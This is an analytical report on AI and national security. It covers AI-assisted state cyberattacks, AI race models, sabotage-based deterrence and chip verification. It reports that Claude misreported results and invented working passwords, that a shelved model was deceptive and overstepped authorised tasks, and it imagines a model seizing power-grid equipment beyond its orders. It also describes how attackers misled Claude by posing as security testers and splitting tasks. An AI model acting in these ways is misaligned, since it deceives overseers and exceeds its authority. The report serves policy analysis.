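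The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes checking its findings. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 at once.

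Claude often exaggerated its findings, and it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check everything.

Outside researchers also criticised Anthropic's account. The company published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same intruders, and did not explain how it knew that China was responsible. It first claimed thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic also sells Claude for defence, and its report recommends AI for that purpose. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but later attacks reported by other companies make the general account easier to believe.

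Chinese state hackers had been breaking into companies and ministries for two decades before Claude existed. They would probably have attacked many of the same organisations without it, but with more people or fewer targets at a time.

### Better tools for finding and using flaws

Models improved quickly over the following months. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

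Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Some security specialists thought governments had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real advance but said the alarm did not match what was known about using such abilities in practice, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found Mythos-like models worked best when skilled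 people directed them.

By mid-November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and said researchers had found most of them with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Most of these flaws have caused no harm. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers began to exploit in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of new flaws, down from 1.9% a year earlier (VulnCheck, 2026, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). Of the 1,061 flaws it then knew had been found with AI, attackers had exploited 14.

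However, the number of exploited flaws can rise even when the percentage falls. Google's researchers, who count differently, found 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The yearly rate for 2026 is about two-thirds higher. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study repairs, since comparing a program before and after a repair can reveal what was wrong with it. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released its repair, and a hospital that took two months to install a repair today would probably be in more danger than one that did so then.

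### State attacks during the wars of 2026

In October 2026 a Chinese-linked group called Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, according to the security company CrowdStrike (Sabin, 2026, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*). That is about seven times as many targets as Anthropic had reported a year earlier, though it is unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. The group combined Artex, an AI tool for testing security, with two language models, and its targets included government agencies in Europe, Latin America and the Middle East.

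Faster attacks can be easier to detect. Google said in November that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated AI attack, but their tools left obvious traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google did not link them to a government. A spy who wants to stay hidden for years may still prefer to work slowly.

The most visible sabotage of the autumn apparently needed no AI. On the night of 11 October, hackers got into the refrigeration controls of hundreds of French supermarkets, started continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50°C. Losses came to several million euros, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). Attacks in at least seven more countries followed on 1 and 2 November. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber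 Sabotage* (2026) reports that French authorities also confirmed tampering with cold stores at three national blood service sites. France blamed Iran, which was at war with the United States and Israel. Sabin found no clear evidence that the attackers had used AI, and one expert thought they had simply exploited unsecured equipment.

### Could a cyberattack kill a million people?

Martin ranks cyberattacks with biological weapons as the most worrying AI-assisted weapons in the near term. In one imagined scenario, hackers backed by a rogue state attack an enemy's financial system. The malware spreads through AI systems in banks, hospitals and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. The argument is that water pumps, card payments, petrol stations and cold stores all need electricity and working computers, and few cities could manage for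 long without them.

Real cyberattacks on power grids have been much milder. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within six hours by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. Russian missiles have since done far more lasting damage to the same grid. Engineers can reinstall software in days or weeks, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, so an attacker who wants lasting harm has to break machinery. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It took years to develop for one particular plant, and Iran replaced the machines.

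Hurricane Maria gives a rough idea of how deadly a long blackout can be. It destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some places had no power for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over the first five months, in a population of about 3.3 million. At that rate, a blackout would have to affect about 1.1 billion people to kill a million. The storm itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico, but the island also received outside help, which might not come if a whole continent lost power in winter. Even so, a cyberattack would probably have to disable several large countries for months, or start a war, to kill a million people.

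AI could make such an attack easier, because an agent that can read engineering manuals could help adapt it to many different plants. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on such multi-step simulations. But the institute's simulated networks, unlike a real power company's, had no staff trying to stop the intruder.

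Defenders have the same models as attackers. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claims frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

The FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically, before a person has time to respond (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying wide access to abilities that favour attackers while defenders catch up.

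Defenders must repair flaws as well as find them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for Mythos had produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published flaws. AI will probably help banks and large technology companies more than small water utilities or hospitals that run old software, as those hit by WannaCry did.

### Blaming the wrong country

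On 6 November Sabin quoted a former FBI official who called Russia "a reasonable first suspect" for the refrigerator attacks across Europe. The Kremlin dismissed such claims as ridiculous (Kitson, 2026, *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*). Three days later France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the October attack and promised consequences (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*). Both suspicions could be right, since different hackers may have carried out the October and November attacks.

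French prosecutors said the methods matched those of a known Iranian unit, and cited the use of Farsi and internet addresses in Iran. Language and addresses alone would be weak evidence, because an attacker can fake both. In 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in the name of Islamic State, but investigators later traced the attack to Russian hackers.

AI may make such mistakes more common. Investigators often recognise a group by the software it writes for itself, but the hackers who used Claude relied overwhelmingly on free tools that anyone can download. Anthropic could at least read what they had asked Claude to do, but if a government runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no outside company has a record of its requests.

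As with nuclear false alarms, a mistake is most dangerous when a government already expects an attack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the break-ins to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli before anyone retaliated.

A state that identifies the intruders in its networks may still not know what they want, because a spy reading a power company's files may need the same access as a saboteur who plans to cut the power. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had hidden in the networks of American energy, water and transport operators so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) describes the resulting security dilemma, in which states break into each other's networks partly to defend themselves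 and the victim cannot tell this from preparation for war. The dilemma would be most frightening if the intruders were in a nuclear warning system.

So far, governments have been slow to answer cyberattacks with force. After Iran attacked Albania's government computers in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead. France summoned the Iranian ambassador and promised European sanctions. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in a 2019 study that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects.

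That restraint has been fairly easy because almost nobody died. An attack that killed hundreds of hospital patients during a war would put leaders under much more pressure, and they might have to respond before investigators were sure who was responsible. France took four weeks to accuse Iran publicly over the supermarkets.

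## The race for the most capable AI

Some officials and AI researchers expect AI to become better than people at nearly all mental work, a level they call superintelligence. They think the first state to build it could dominate the others. A government that believed this would have a reason to deploy a system it could not supervise, or to attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence. No state is known to have caused a catastrophe in either of these ways, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and from what companies and governments have said and done.

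### Why a lead might seem decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two kinds of advantage that AI could give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's infrastructure, for instance with a cyberweapon, but the rival's nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection, perhaps because AI could find every missile submarine or direct a defence that stopped every missile.

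A state might get that far ahead if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year. A six-month lead would then equal about five years of progress at the old rate.

A rival would have reason to fear that the leading state could dictate terms if it kept control of its AI, and that the AI could harm everyone if the state lost control. According to the paper, this pressure might lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". By comparison, it reports that before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

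### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the AI first. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

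A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, skipping precautions is the easiest way to get ahead.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one lowers its safety to 0.9 while the other stays completely safe, it wins 59.5% of the time and expects about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. They stop there because a team that cut further to 0.4 would lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. Each team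 then expects half of what it would if both were completely safe, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If e is only 0.5, the first cut does not pay. A team that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9 would expect about 0.74 instead of 0.75, so both stay safe. In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose

s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

The table gives the chance of disaster in several versions of the race, calculated from the paper's formulas. Skill counts for twice as much in the last row (μ = 2) as in the others (μ = 1).

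| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes every race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, a race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and if all the teams are weak, the winner will be one that took them.

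When everyone's capability is public, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by lowering its own safety to overtake it. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster at e = 1 and a 40% risk at e = 0.5.

A state that is sure it will lose to a perfectly careful rival unless it rushes ahead will accept any risk of disaster smaller than its enmity, e. It gets 1 − e if it lets the rival win and expects s if it rushes. A government that valued its rival's success at 70% of its own would accept a risk of almost 30%, about 100,000 times Compton's limit.

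### What changes when rivals can respond

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others, and only the winner's precautions matter. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers who skip safety procedures move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves, which fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe.

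When a catastrophe would harm everyone, a player may see no point in caution, because waiting offers no protection if a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

Players who can watch each other may do better. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, both stop at or before a definite point. A firm can stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are also outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other is probably reckless, disaster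 is the only outcome.

This differs from the 2013 result because firms in the newer model learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond, whereas Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice. Better information can still backfire in the newer model, because a firm that expects to notice quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

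*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger grows as the most capable AI gets further ahead of that research. Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. If the firms pace themselves to match the research, they give up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth, so both are better off pacing if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year. Each may still be tempted to race, because a firm gains more by advancing alone than when both advance. The paper finds that firms always race when the risk is low, may race or pace when it is intermediate, and can sustain pacing but not permanent racing when it is high. Pacing is harder if firms can hide their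 newest models, since a firm that secretly races can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But a firm in their model loses only its profits in a disaster, while a government might care about its population, which would favour pacing. A government might also care more than a firm does about its rival losing.

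Some philosophers and policy researchers doubt that states have a reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments depend on leaders recognising the danger, and the models do not explain how that would happen.

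### Would a government use a model it could not control?

AI companies now have models that fall short in the companies' own tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

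In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Most of these employees probably have a financial interest in releasing new models, which makes their doubts more believable.

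The same reports show companies holding back. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Anthropic had already restricted Mythos. But an AI system kept on a company's own servers can still do harm, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Such a system is also a hidden capability, which makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A company's caution restrains a government only if the government lets the company decide. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and he or a successor might try the same with a shelved model. Suppose intelligence officers report that China's military is using a similar model to defend its networks. The Pentagon, whose strategy already treats delay as worse than imperfect alignment, puts the shelved model on a classified network and instructs it to monitor Chinese power companies. The model takes control of the companies' equipment in order to monitor them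 better, and several cities lose power. Beijing would take the blackouts for an American attack, and few people in Washington would know enough to explain what had happened.

Nobody has shown that a government has deployed a model over its developer's safety objections. Military commanders also have good reasons to reject an AI that exceeds its orders, since it could endanger their own troops. They would be more likely to risk using one if they believed they were about to lose anyway, or if secrecy kept its test results from the people who could stop its use.

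### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, thinks states could deter one another by threatening sabotage. He set out the idea with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If a state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, each would have little reason to try.

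Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- Spies read the developers' messages and hack their phones.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
- Armed forces strike the data centre or power plant.
- The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

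They expect the early steps to be enough in most cases, and say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, states would tell each other what the steps are, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They compare that agreement to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections.

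The proposal relies on one state's fear to constrain another, which is unusual because fear has more often led governments to remove constraints. The same fear could also lead a state to attack too early.

### Red lines, hidden sites and escalation

A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows what would trigger it. Publishing the ladder lets a rival see what might happen to it, but not which actions would trigger a response. A company can train an office assistant and a weapons designer on the same chips, and a rival watching the building may not be able to tell which it is training. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which companies can reach gradually, without crossing a clear line on any one day. They propose inspection, possibly by AI systems that could examine a project's code and report only whether it obeyed the agreed limits, though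 they admit that this is speculative.

A threatened state could also hide its project or spread it among many sites. The paper argues that burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while spies and hackers could still get in. This argument is persuasive for one enormous site but weaker for several. If an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each of six sites, independently of the others, it has only about a 53% chance of disabling them all. Once training is finished, the developer can also copy the model to other data centres, so a rival must strike before then or accept that the model will survive.

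Attacks can also make a programme harder to find. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction in Iraq. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed did much more than the bombing to stop that effort.

The most serious problem is escalation. A missile strike on a data centre might kill few people, but if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons, its leaders might expect further attacks and decide to retaliate. The paper argues that cyberattacks would usually make such a strike unnecessary, and that putting data centres in remote places would protect civilians if one happened. It also notes that training runs are unpredictable, so a sabotaged run can look like bad luck. This helps a saboteur avoid blame, but it weakens the deterrent,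 since a state that blames bad luck will try again. A frightened government could also blame its rival for a failure that nobody caused.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is harder to maintain than nuclear deterrence, which only requires a state to refrain from attacking. Under MAIM, a state would have to stop developing a technology that it also wants for its economy, and its rivals might have to sabotage its AI projects again each time it rebuilt them. Governments have considered such attacks before. The United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

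States can also try to cut off a rival's chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that Western AI companies use, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a Chinese invasion would hurt Western AI much more than China's. A war over Taiwan could therefore more plausibly kill a million people than a raid on a data centre could, though China claimed the island long before AI mattered.

### Is the advantage real?

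The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is unlikely to give anyone a sudden decisive advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improvements in AI from its spread through the economy, which depends on how quickly people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise the work. On this view, a government with a much better model would still need years to build and test new weapons and train people to use them, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime.

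AI improved very quickly in 2026. Models solved famous problems in mathematics and could do software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This makes very powerful AI look closer, but it does not refute the argument that institutions change slowly, as with the Pentagon's ageing target database.

The argument is weaker for hacking, where one agency can use a new model without changing the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

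The war with Iran gives some reason to doubt that faster targeting alone wins wars. American forces had far better AI, yet months of war did not stop Iran's attacks on them. Much stronger AI might still give a much larger advantage. For now, the greater danger may be that leaders overestimate AI's power and act on that belief, since a government can attack a rival's project even if the project would never have worked.

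### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about these risks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also established a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as promising another exchange by the end of November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

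Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could help in the power-company example above, if Washington admitted the mistake and Beijing believed it. But leaders do not always take such calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

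Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

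This goes further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons but is vaguer. Bessent did not say what counts as a major action, and humans were involved in the strikes on Gaza and Minab. The race continued during the talks. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

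### Limits that inspectors could check

AI company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September he called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for this. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

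Nuclear inspectors could use physical evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for determining whether an AI model will do something dangerous.

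Chips are easier to inspect than models. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose licences that record where each advanced chip is, cameras that reveal tampering, and chips that report their rough location. If a country declared a million chips and secretly moved 5% of them, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. These checks would not catch chips that the country never declared, although a large secret data centre would be hard to hide from satellites. They also would not show what the chips were doing, so inspectors would need access to the data centre's records to enforce a limit on dangerous training.

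Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the same abilities that would trigger a pause, and because a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. That may be too pessimistic, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can restrain themselves without a treaty if the risk is high enough and they can see what their rivals are doing. American and Chinese officials could start by exchanging results from tests in which models escaped control, with the technical details removed. Each side would have to believe the other's results, but could check many of them by running the same tests on its own models.
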